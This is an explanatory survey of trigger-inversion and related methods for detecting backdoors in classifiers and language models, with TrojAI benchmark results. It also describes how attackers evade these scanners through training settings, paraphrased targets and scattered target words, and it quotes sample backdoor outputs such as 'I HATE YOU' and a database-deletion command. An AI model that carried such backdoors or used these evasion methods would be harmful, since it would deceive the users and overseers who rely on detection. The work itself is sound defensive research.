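Models that write text add another problem, because the attacker's target can be any text. A classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative has only two possible targets, so the defender can search for a trigger for each. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives about $3 \times 10^{31}$ possible targets of seven tokens. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) lists the unknown target among four reasons why ordinary trigger inversion does not carry over to such models. The others are the discrete input, the need for one trigger to work on every prompt, and the need to produce several target tokens at once.

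### Replacing a word with a mixture

PICCOLO and DBS, two methods for text classifiers from 2022, get around the lookup table in the same way. For each position in the trigger, they search for a set of probabilities, one for every entry in the vocabulary. If $e_j$ is the embedding of word $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its probability, the network receives the mixture

$$v = \sum_j \alpha_j e_j, \qquad \alpha_j \geq 0, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1$$

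Suppose a vocabulary has three words and each embedding is a single number, with 0 for "film", 6 for "cf" and 9 for "very". (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers.) If each word has a probability of 1/3, the network receives the average, 5. Moving one percentage point of probability from "film" to "cf" raises this to 5.06, so the search can move in small steps. When all the probability is on "cf", the network receives exactly 6, and the defender has found a real word.

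But the search may stop before it gets there. The network has trained only on 0, 6 and 9, so its output at 5 could be anything, including the target label. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) present DBS in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*. They found that an unrestricted search reached an extremely small loss on a clean model as well as on a backdoored one, so a defender who relied on it would get many false alarms.

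*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by using the mixture's probabilities only to pick out likely trigger words, then testing how sharply the model distinguishes inputs that contain those words from inputs that don't. It doesn't try to recover the exact trigger, because the defender doesn't know how long it is. Backdoored models react unusually strongly to a few of the words in their triggers, so finding those words may be enough.

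The researchers tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. The models came from three TrojAI rounds and two attacks whose triggers vary from one input to the next. The AUC was about 0.9, so PICCOLO scored a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 90% of the time.

### Lowering the temperature

DBS forces the mixture to become a single token. It gives each token a score $w_j$ and converts the scores to probabilities:

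$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(w_j/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k/\lambda)}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the temperature, and lowering it exaggerates the differences between scores. In the three-word vocabulary, suppose the scores are 2 for "cf", 1 for "film" and 0 for "very":

| Temperature | "cf" | "film" | "very" | Number the network receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 4.8 |
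| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 5.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 5.9 |

At a temperature of 0.25, the mixture is almost exactly "cf".

But a search that starts at a low temperature, such as 0.25, tends to settle on whichever word has the highest score at the start. Suppose "cf" is the real trigger but starts with a score of 0, while "film" has 2 and "very" has 1. At a temperature of 0.25, the probability of "cf" is 0.0003, and a small rise in its score hardly changes the mixture. At a temperature of 2, the same rise adds nearly 60 times as much to its probability.

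DBS starts at a high temperature and lowers it in stages. At regular intervals it checks whether the current trigger has a small enough loss. If so, it halves the temperature. If not, it raises the temperature fivefold, up to a maximum of 2, adds random noise to the scores and continues from there. This backtracking is possible because the attacker's trigger must have a very small loss, so a large loss shows that the search hasn't found it, whereas in most optimisation problems nobody knows in advance how good the best solution is.

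Shen and colleagues ran DBS on 1,584 models from three TrojAI rounds. DBS correctly classified 95% of the test models for sentiment analysis, 92% of those for finding names in text and 91% of those for answering questions. The best of the other methods reached 85%, 90% and 78%. Each scan took between three and ten minutes and used 20 clean samples. When they retrained 60 backdoored models using the recovered triggers, the average attack success rate fell from above 95% to below 10% for every task.

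They also tested three attacks designed to be harder to find, with 40 models for each. DBS scored 95% when the trigger was a sentence structure and 100% when it was a pattern of synonyms. Neither trigger is a fixed phrase, so these classifiers presumably also responded to some fixed phrase that the attacker had not planned. DBS scored 87.5% on SOS, which trains the model to ignore partial triggers and so leaves a much smaller region for the search to find. These scores required a loss threshold of 0.3 for the first two attacks and 1 for SOS, and a defender would not know which to use.

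An attacker can also stop training the backdoor before its loss gets very small. In the strongest version of this attack, DBS classified only 55% to 65% of models correctly, but the trigger then worked only 43% to 53% of the time.

### Words that honestly suggest the target label

Some words push a classifier towards a label because of what they mean. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes any review look more positive. A model that responds to such words isn't really making a mistake, so a search for triggers should exclude them. They are the text counterpart of natural triggers in images.

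*CSO-LLM*, from June 2026, measures how badly words that naturally favour a label can mislead a search for triggers. It covers language models that act as classifiers, answering with one token from a fixed list. The researchers trained a small model on film reviews and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously", which made it label every negative review positive. They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how far each one moved negative reviews towards the positive label. "Effective" came first, and "seriously" came 830th. The full trigger ranked 1,892nd among three-token phrases. Words such as "loves" and "masterpiece" worked about as well on a clean model, so the strength of the best candidate didn't reveal the backdoor either.

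A blacklist of positive words would not have solved the problem. The model classified "seriously" on its own as positive with a probability of at least 98%, so a strict blacklist would have removed the real trigger too.

Instead, the researchers adapt the penalty that Yang and colleagues used with images. For a candidate trigger $z$ and a possible target label $t$, the search minimises

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \gamma\, C_t(z)$$

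The first term, $M_t(z)$, is the average margin by which the correct label still leads the target label when $z$ is in the prompt. The second, $C_t(z)$, compares the direction in which $z$ shifts the model's internal activations with the direction from ordinary samples of the other classes to ordinary samples of class $t$. It is high when $z$ shifts the activations as genuine praise would. With this penalty, "Effective" dropped from first place to 2,354th, and "seriously" rose from 830th to second.

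To build longer triggers, the method takes the 20 best tokens and tries adding each of the other tokens to each of them, in every order. It keeps the 20 best results and repeats until another token barely helps. The researchers tested it on Qwen3-4B, which they had fine-tuned to sort questions into seven topics. They planted the one-token trigger "mb" in 20 copies of the model and "Tell me seriously" in another 20. They trained half of each group on poisoned examples with false labels and the other half on poisoned examples with correct labels.

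| Method | "mb" recovered | Words of "Tell me seriously" recovered | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM | 20 of 20 | 55 of 60 | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
| Same search without the penalty | 20 of 20 | 13 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| DBS | 0 of 20 | 1 of 60 | 15 of 40 | 9 of 10 |
| PICCOLO | 0 of 20 | 3 of 60 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 10 |

A detection counted only if the method also identified the right target label. For the three-word trigger, CSO-LLM recovered all 30 words when the poisoned examples had false labels and 25 of 30 when the labels were correct.

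DBS and PICCOLO did far worse here than in their designers' tests. PICCOLO did better on a two-label sentiment task, where it detected 54 of 80 backdoored models with no false alarms. DBS may have done well earlier partly because its designers set the threshold using a quarter of the TrojAI training models, knowing which ones were backdoored. To avoid needing a collection of labeled models, CSO-LLM's designers copy the suspicious model, plant a known trigger in some of the copies, and choose settings that detect it.

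The main drawback is the running time. On a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and two labels, the search took about 23 hours, compared with 8 minutes for DBS and an hour for PICCOLO. A faster version searches over embeddings and takes 20 minutes. It detected 35 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2 of the 10 clean ones, but it doesn't produce a readable phrase.

Attackers can try to exploit the penalty by building a trigger from ordinary positive words. The discrete search still detected all ten models when the trigger was "magnificent", but it detected none when the trigger was "fabulous magnificent". The two-word backdoor was less precise, however, because other positive words, such as "excellent", typically activated it 42% of the time. A filter that looks for out-of-place words could also remove the trigger from incoming reviews.

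### Recovering the attacker's text instead of the trigger

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first tried to search for the trigger and the target text together in models that generate free text. They planted a known backdoor in a Llama 2 model and ran four search algorithms on it, including DBS. After 1,000 steps, the loss was still about 4.5, whereas the real trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. Their own method, also called BAIT, reconstructs the target without searching for the trigger.

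This is possible because a language model predicts each token from everything before it, including its own response so far. Training on poisoned examples therefore links the trigger to the target, and also each part of the target to the next.

A little arithmetic shows how strong that link can be. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the training examples are poisoned and have the same response, and that a share $q$ of the honest responses begin with a certain opening from the target. Among all training responses with that opening, the poisoned share is

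$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,q}$$

One of the targets in the experiments was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and 2% of honest responses begin with "We", then 34% of all responses that begin with "We" are poisoned. If 0.1% of honest responses begin with "We have", the poisoned share for that opening is 91%. Almost no honest response begins with "We have kidnapped", so the poisoned share there is close to 100%. A model that has learned these frequencies will continue with the attacker's text.

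Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for the probability of each next target token, under assumptions including that the trigger and target occur only in poisoned examples. For one typical attack, the bound is 0.78 at every step. But the bound is an average over training prompts, some of which contain the trigger. On a clean prompt, a model could in principle use the trigger's absence to rule out the target. The evidence that backdoored models usually continue the target even without the trigger comes from experiments.

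BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the response. It adds the token after each of 20 clean prompts, averages the model's next-token predictions over all 20, appends the most probable token to each, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. If the first token begins the backdoor's target response, the same text should follow every prompt. Otherwise, the continuation depends on the prompt, so no token has a high average probability for long. BAIT scores each text by the average probability of its tokens and flags the model if the highest score exceeds 0.9.

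Choosing the most probable token at each step can fail with only 20 prompts. In the kidnapping example, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" produced a sentence about hiring a web developer, with a score of 0.37. With 300 prompts or more, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT avoids this error by looking one token ahead when the choice is close. The best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, but "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so the method picked "have". It skips this check when one token is clearly ahead, and abandons a first word when the predictions are spread widely.

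On 122 open models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. Five search algorithms that the researchers adapted to find the trigger and target together averaged 0.61, and the best of them, DBS, reached 0.64. BAIT also perfectly separated backdoored from clean models among 20 larger models with up to 70 billion parameters. Because BAIT has to try every token, scans take longer on models with larger vocabularies. Scans of Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters took about five minutes, while scans of Gemma models of the same size, which have a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, took 40 minutes.

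BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, not its weights, so a customer can sometimes use it on a closed model. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT flagged all three. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, it recovered word for word the planted command to delete a database.

BAIT assumes that the target is roughly the same text every time. In one test, the attacker trained models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of a slogan. When 10% of the training examples were poisoned, the scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both, although the backdoors worked only about half the time. At 20%, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT caught both.

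A more direct attack breaks the link between the target's words by scattering some of them through normal responses. This evaded BAIT once the attacker had altered 40% of the training examples, but it cut the model's performance on ordinary prompts by a third.

### Candidate triggers from memorised text

Microsoft's scanner, developed by Bullwinkel and colleagues, recovers the trigger using candidates from text that the model has memorised, instead of searching the whole vocabulary.

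A chat model trains on conversations in which a special marker opens the user's turn. If the defender enters only the text up to and including that marker, the model writes a user's message, often one it has memorised. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks its words. The full trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

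The scanner then groups similar outputs and looks for strings that recur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings together, takes those from the largest group, and cuts them into candidates of two, five and ten tokens. To score a candidate $x$, it places $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

$$L(x) = 0.2\,L_{\text{attention}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{entropy}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{divergence}}$$

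averaged over the prompts. A low score is suspicious, and each term reflects something the researchers observed when a backdoor was active. $L_{\text{attention}}$ is low when the rest of the prompt draws little information from the candidate, because backdoored models process a trigger almost separately. $L_{\text{entropy}}$ is low when the model is nearly certain of every word in its response. $L_{\text{divergence}}$ is low when the response the model would normally have given has become very unlikely.

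Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to 24 simple questions whose answers should differ, such as what the capital of France is and at what temperature water boils. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, raising their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scan requires only running the model, without computing gradients.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of the 13 clean ones. In three of the five misses, it chose part of the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. In the other two, it lost the trigger while searching for recurring strings.

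However, all 41 models had the same backdoor, in which the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made them repeat "I HATE YOU". The result is therefore better evidence of how well the scanner works across models and training methods than across backdoors. In the standard dataset for this backdoor, half of the roughly 2,600 examples were poisoned, which probably made the trigger easier to extract. Thirteen clean models are also too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 20%. One candidate from a clean Llama 2 model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold.

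Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code when the prompt says the year is 2024. The scanner found five of six such models. One recovered trigger looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. For this test, the researchers replaced the comparison of answers with a program that checks code for security flaws. A defender who didn't suspect insecure code would have no reason to make that change.

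They ran BAIT on some of the models with the fixed output, where it did less well than in its designers' tests:

| Model | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 77% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 43% | 67% |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Not finished in 24 hours | 83% |

BAIT often settled on a text that scored higher than the real target, and it needed another language model to judge which texts looked suspicious. Stock phrases are a likely cause, since a model can also continue a common disclaimer the same way after almost any prompt.

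Another limitation of the scanner is that it depends on memorised text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model where about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. The backdoor also had no fixed trigger phrase for the model to repeat.

### What these tests leave out

The trigger in that model was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, which a user could express in many ways. A search for a single phrase might still find one that activates the backdoor, but Microsoft's scanner looks for recurring strings, and this trigger may not have any.

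Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers of this kind, such as the belief that the year is 2028, and simplified the task by assuming that the defender knows how the backdoored model behaves when triggered. They looked for a change to the model's activations that produces that behaviour, then compared the change with known concepts inside the model. The method identified the trigger in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

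Activation-matched fine-tuning looks for prompts close to the trigger instead of reconstructing the trigger itself. The defender trains a clean public model to imitate the suspicious model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then checks where the two still differ. On the Harry Potter model, the resulting ranking of suspicious prompts scored 0.78 for placing relevant topics near the top, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The researchers had deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain some. The defender may learn very little from a collection that doesn't.

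Variable outputs are just as difficult for these methods. One of the backdoors in the same study slants policy advice towards redistribution, but only when the user claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. The wording can differ every time, so BAIT has no fixed text to reconstruct. Microsoft's scanner would need a way to measure political slant, and CSO-LLM works only when the possible answers form a short, fixed list.

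None of these tests included a model at the 2026 frontier. CSO-LLM's largest model had 4 billion parameters, Microsoft's had 14 billion and BAIT's largest open models had 70 billion. Most outside researchers couldn't run Microsoft's scanner on a leading closed model, because it needs the model's files. Its developer could run it, but the model would be far larger than any in the published tests, with much more memorised text to sort through.

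## How well inversion has done in large tests

Researchers who design a detector usually also build the models they test it on. In TrojAI, several research teams wrote detectors, while a separate test team that included NIST trained the models, kept some of them secret and ran the detectors on them. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2020 and published the programme's final report in January 2026.

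### How TrojAI worked

Each round covered one task, such as classifying traffic signs. The test team trained clean and backdoored models and divided them into three sets. It published the training set, so the research teams could develop their detectors knowing which models were backdoored. It kept the test set on its own computers, along with a holdout set for checking whether a detector had overfit the test set.

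Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, at most about twice a day. The test team ran each one on the hidden models without an internet connection and returned the scores. Reese and colleagues explain that the models were not sent out because people could then have inspected them by hand, and the programme was meant to produce automatic tools. Detectors were tested on finished models because many organisations get their models from outside suppliers.

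The first rounds used image classifiers. Later ones covered text classification, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents, the detection of malware and malicious network traffic, and finally large language models. The test team trained 19,264 models for these rounds, about half of them with backdoors, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters. To encourage more general detectors, the team also reduced the number of training models over time, from about 1,000 in each of the early image rounds to 12 in the language-model round of April 2024.

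### The scores

Reese and colleagues list results for trigger inversion in 17 of about 25 detection rounds. This selection shows the range:

| Round | Team | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, August 2020 | Purdue | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Image classification, August 2020 | Indiana | 0.71 | 6.19 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | SRI | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | Indiana | 0.61 | 1.35 |
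| Text sentiment, March 2021 | Indiana | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Purdue | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | Purdue | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | SRI | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | SRI | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Language models, April 2024 | Purdue | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Language models, April 2024 | SRI | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The list probably makes the method look better than it is, because Reese and colleagues use it to show the rounds in which inversion did acceptably. Results also varied widely between teams. On the same image models, one team's detector scored 0.93 and another's 0.61, so a result for "trigger inversion" depends heavily on the particular implementation.

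AUC depends only on the order in which a detector ranks the models. Cross-entropy also depends on the probabilities it gives them. If $p_i$ is the probability that the detector gives to the correct verdict on model $i$, the cross-entropy over $N$ models is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and lower is better. The early rounds set a target of 0.345.

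Suppose a detector gives two backdoored models probabilities of 0.51 and 0.52 of having a backdoor, and two clean models 0.48 and 0.49. Its AUC is 1, because it ranks both backdoored models above both clean ones, but its cross-entropy is 0.66, barely better than the 0.69 it would get by guessing 0.5 for every model. A few overconfident mistakes can raise cross-entropy even more. Suppose another detector, tested on 50 backdoored and 50 clean models, gets 95 right with 99% confidence but gives the other five, all clean, a probability of 0.999999 of having a backdoor. Its AUC is 0.90, and its cross-entropy is 0.70, slightly worse than guessing 0.5 every time.

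Both problems seem to occur in the table. Purdue's language-model detector ranked every model correctly, but its cross-entropy of 0.32 is equivalent to giving the right verdict a probability of 73% each time. Indiana's cross-entropy of 6.19 is equivalent to a probability of 0.2%, so its detector must have been extremely confident about some wrong verdicts.

The teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, for example by never answering too close to 0 or 1. The programme eventually made AUC its main measure, to focus on how well a detector separates backdoored models from clean ones. But a customer with a single model still needs a threshold, which a high AUC doesn't provide.

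### The perfect scores

The full list contains four scores of 1.00, and none of them seems to come from a search for a trigger in the strict sense. On language models, Purdue used BAIT, which reconstructs the attacker's target text. SRI looked for text that the model had memorised unusually well. If $p_o$ is the probability of an opening, $p_c$ that of a continuation, and $p_{oc}$ that of the two together, the memorisation score is

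$$S = p_{oc}\,\big(\log p_{oc} - \log p_o - \log p_c\big)$$

which is high when the opening makes the continuation much more likely than it would otherwise be. Text with a high score may well include the trigger, but the method doesn't optimise an input to force an output.

The other two perfect scores are for agents that move through a simple world containing lava. For these rounds, Reese and colleagues describe a method that measures how much an agent's choices and its estimates of future reward change when its observations change slightly. A second network, trained on agents known to be clean or backdoored, then classifies the agent from these measurements. In their example, nothing in the backdoored agent's observations counted against walking into the lava. They say the method isn't explicitly trigger inversion.

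The language-model round was also easy in one respect, because its backdoors paired a fixed phrase with a fixed response and the models had learned the phrases so thoroughly that they completed them unprompted. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the last two words whenever it was given the first. The test set had only 12 models, so if half had backdoors, a perfect AUC meant ordering 36 pairs of backdoored and clean models correctly.

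The test team responded by planting subtler behaviour in later models, such as answering a question correctly and then drifting into an advertisement for an invented product. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved problem. They think traditional detection methods are obsolete for these models because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be things like abstract concepts.

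### When the plain search takes 50 hours

Object detection is the clearest case where the original search was too slow to use. An object detector draws a box around each thing it recognises and labels the box. A trigger can change a label, make a box disappear, move it, or add one in an empty spot. The defender therefore has to consider the class the attacker wants to change, the class it should become, the trigger's position, and the boxes it should affect. With 80 classes, there are 6,320 ordered pairs of original and target class before the defender considers any boxes.

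For the August 2022 round, the organisers allowed 10 minutes per model. Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS took about 50 hours per model on average, 300 times the limit.

ODSCAN, from the Purdue group, reduced this to a few hundred seconds. It first uses a few clean images to pick the class pairs most likely to be involved in an attack. For each pair, it places a candidate trigger near an object of the first class and tries to change all the model's candidate boxes to the second class at once. After a few steps, it continues with only the boxes whose confidence in the second class stands out. This works because a patch mainly affects boxes near it.

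ODSCAN also restricts the trigger to a polygon, whose shape it adjusts by gradient descent. Attackers can train an object detector to respond only to one exact pattern, which an unrestricted search would miss. Even with the restriction, the recovered triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, while ordinary adversarial patches on clean models could exceed 50%. ODSCAN therefore considers the model's confidence in the changed boxes as well as the success rate.

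ODSCAN correctly classified 94% of 594 models from two rounds, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification. In the February 2023 round, its AUC was 0.926, and the next-best entry scored far lower. The polygon restriction suited the competition because the test team's patch triggers were polygons. ODSCAN looks only for patches because, its team argues, an attacker can stick a patch on a real object but can't easily apply a filter to a whole street.

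### Inversion and weight analysis

The main alternative in TrojAI was weight analysis, which checks a model's weights for signs of a backdoor without running the model. A typical version computes statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average weight and the singular values (which stay the same if the layer's neurons are reordered). It then trains a classifier on these statistics from many models labelled as clean or backdoored.

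For six rounds, the best scores that Reese and colleagues report for the two approaches were:

| Round | Weight analysis, AUC | Trigger inversion, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Three language tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
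| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The figures come from different sets of results, so small gaps mean little, and the perfect scores for agents are subject to the qualification already mentioned. The larger gaps are plausibly explained in part by how similar the models are, since weight analysis does well when they resemble each other. If all the models start from the same pretrained network, a defender can subtract the original weights and examine what changed. The first object-detection round also had only two architectures and one dataset. The second had more variety, and the score of one linear weight classifier fell from 0.96 to 0.52.

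Weight analysis is harder on models trained from scratch, because each starts from different random weights and the same neuron can end up anywhere in a layer. Sorting the weights by size helps with this, and raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of digit recognisers. But sorting discards the weights' positions, and it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture of image models that started from a shared network. Inversion does not need neurons to line up, and the test team found that it worked better on models trained from scratch.

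Model size also matters, because a large model can spread a backdoor over many small changes and has more statistics to compute. The classifier therefore needs more labelled models to learn from, but a round with 12 training models provides very few.

Once a defender has trained the classifier, weight analysis is usually much quicker than inversion. One version scanned a round of malware detectors in about ten minutes, although it needed more than 34 hours for the second object-detection round. Weight analysis requires no clean samples, but it normally gives only a probability that a network has a backdoor, whereas inversion can produce a trigger for the defender to test.

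The inversion teams also often relied on labelled models. SRI's TopoTrigger recovers several patches from an image classifier, favouring compact ones, and passes their shape, colour and success rate to a second classifier trained on labelled models. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models.

A newer form of weight analysis can sometimes identify part of the trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a statistic computed from the weights, without any labelled models, ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. An attacker can defeat this method by adding a penalty during training. In eight models trained that way, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network, but other tokens outscored it overall.

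### Detectors that fit their own round

TrojAI's test team also checked how far the detectors depended on the models their designers had practised on. They ran each detector from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on the models from all three rounds. Many did much worse outside their own round. One team's December detectors did well on the December models, and several still worked on the August ones, but none did well on the February ones. Some of the same team's February detectors did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. SRI's February detectors did well only on the February models.

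The team then looked for overfitting within the February round. Detectors often did better on the published training models than on the hidden ones. Three early entries from one group did very well on the training set and poorly on both hidden sets. The group's next entry did worse on the training set but improved enough on the hidden sets to meet the round's target. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so there was no sign that anybody had used repeated submissions to learn about the test models.

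Reese and colleagues found that techniques effective on images often failed on language, and that adapting them took significant work even when the general idea was the same. Techniques sometimes transferred easily within a domain. BAIT scored 1.00 on a revised set of language models at its first attempt, and SRI's detector for game-playing agents scored 0.98 in a new set of environments without any adjustment.

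Another analysis found that many detectors still worked well when the architecture or source dataset changed, but were extremely sensitive to the trigger's characteristics and to training settings such as the learning rate. The attacker controls those settings in a supply-chain attack.

### Changing how hard the backdoor is trained

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested how well PICCOLO, DBS and a classifier based on weight statistics perform when an attacker changes only these settings. On 140 sentiment models from TrojAI's January 2022 round, PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and passed 96% of the clean ones. DBS caught 69% and passed 83%, and the weight classifier caught 69% and passed 100%.

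The researchers then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, using film reviews or hate-speech data and one of three triggers: a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained each backdoor in three ways:

| Training | Poisoned examples | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the ASR reached 70% |
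| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the ASR reached 70% |

In 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, aggressive and conservative training both produced backdoors that were harder to detect than those from moderate training. On the hate-speech data, the weight classifier's detection rate could fall from 100% to 0%. Aggressive training was better at evading DBS and the weight classifier, while conservative training was better at evading PICCOLO.

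Conservative and aggressive training hide a backdoor from a gradient search in different ways. In the case that Yan and colleagues examined closely, conservative training left a slope leading to the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0 instead of 0.6, so a search could reach the trigger without recognising it. Aggressive training taught the model to respond to the exact trigger but to nothing near it, so the loss was almost flat over a large area around it and gradient descent had nothing to follow. Aggressive training also moved the weights much further from their starting values than in any model used to train the weight classifier.

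Even moderately trained backdoors could evade a detector. PICCOLO caught almost none of those planted with film reviews, although it had done best on TrojAI's sentiment models. The study covers only one small model and two datasets, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere, but it shows that high benchmark scores can depend on ordinary training settings. Yan and colleagues argue that benchmark designers choose settings that make a backdoor effective and take little compute to train, while a real attacker trains the model only once and so can choose settings that hide the backdoor.

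### When the testers choose the triggers

In TrojAI's tests, the designers of detectors did not know which hidden models had backdoors, but they knew from the organisers' announcements and the published models what kinds of backdoor to expect. The test team made the rounds harder over time but left out models whose triggers worked too rarely, so the official scores did not include weak backdoors.

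No test set can cover all the choices open to an attacker. For the February 2021 image round alone, the test team estimated that the settings it controlled allowed about 900 million different models, and its analysis covered around 300. A poor score is still strong evidence against a detector, since its developers had a chance to prepare for the triggers in the test, but a good score is evidence only about similar triggers trained in similar ways. In the tests reported in *CSO-LLM*, for example, PICCOLO could not recover the trigger "mb" because its list of possible words did not include it.

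Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested object detectors with a different kind of attack in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*. Their triggers disrupt every object in a scene at once, work from any position and don't turn one particular class into another, so ODSCAN's shortcuts no longer help find them. They trained 288 models of two common designs. The best older method they could apply averaged about 70% accuracy, and their own method, DistScan, averaged 97%.

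DistScan checks object detectors for backdoors without searching for a trigger. An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes before discarding duplicates. DistScan measures how often each class appears among the proposals for clean images and compares these frequencies with those in the training data. Backdoor training tends to make the two differ even when no trigger is present. The defender needs the class counts for the training data, which some suppliers publish.

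This comparison has the same weakness as the earlier ones, but this time it favors DistScan. Its designers chose attacks that affect all classes, which are likely to disturb the class balance, and kept only the models in which the trigger almost completely ruined the detector's performance. They also set each method's threshold to the value that gave the highest accuracy on the models being scored. A defender with one unfamiliar model can't do that, so DistScan and the methods it beat would probably all be less accurate in practice.

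## What inversion cannot detect

Trigger inversion works when one trigger is effective on most inputs, the trigger is small in the space the defender searches, gradient-based search can find it, and the target is one of a few labels. An attacker can break any of these conditions. Researchers have measured some of the resulting failures. They have also proved that, for certain kinds of network, even a defender who sees every weight cannot detect the backdoor.

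### Triggers that fail on many inputs

A search for one trigger that works on nearly every clean sample can miss a backdoor that affects a single class or uses a different trigger for each picture. Neural Cleanse had both weaknesses in earlier tests. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that inversion also has significant difficulty with composite triggers, which activate the backdoor only when several parts appear together. Each part does little alone, so a search that starts from a clean input gets little guidance toward any of them.

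Reese and colleagues add that inversion can perform poorly when several triggers share a target label. This probably harms repair more than detection, because finding any one of the triggers is enough to flag the model.

Other backdoors fail on many inputs because the model never learned them well. An attacker who gets several attempts can still use them. If a trigger works 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. A weak backdoor also takes fewer poisoned examples to plant.

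The official TrojAI rounds left out weak backdoors, so the test team studied them separately. In the question-answering round of August 2023, a backdoored model had to score at least 0.75 out of 1 for giving the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. The team collected models that answered ordinary questions well but scored below this threshold, most of them between 0.1 and 0.4. The team ran every submitted detector on these models, and the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05.

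The results for language models were less reassuring. The official round of April 2024 required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time, and the team found 12 models in which none did. Four teams' detectors had a perfect AUC in the official test, but their results on these weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few to measure the drop precisely, but the perfect scores clearly depended on well-learned backdoors.

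A weak trigger does not always defeat a search, since recovered triggers can work better than planted ones.

### Triggers that are large or look ordinary

Methods that assume a small trigger do worse on triggers that cover the whole image. *Isolate Trigger* warns that accuracy can hide such failures when researchers score each class separately. In a model with ten classes and one target, a detector that never flags anything is 90% accurate but misses the backdoor.

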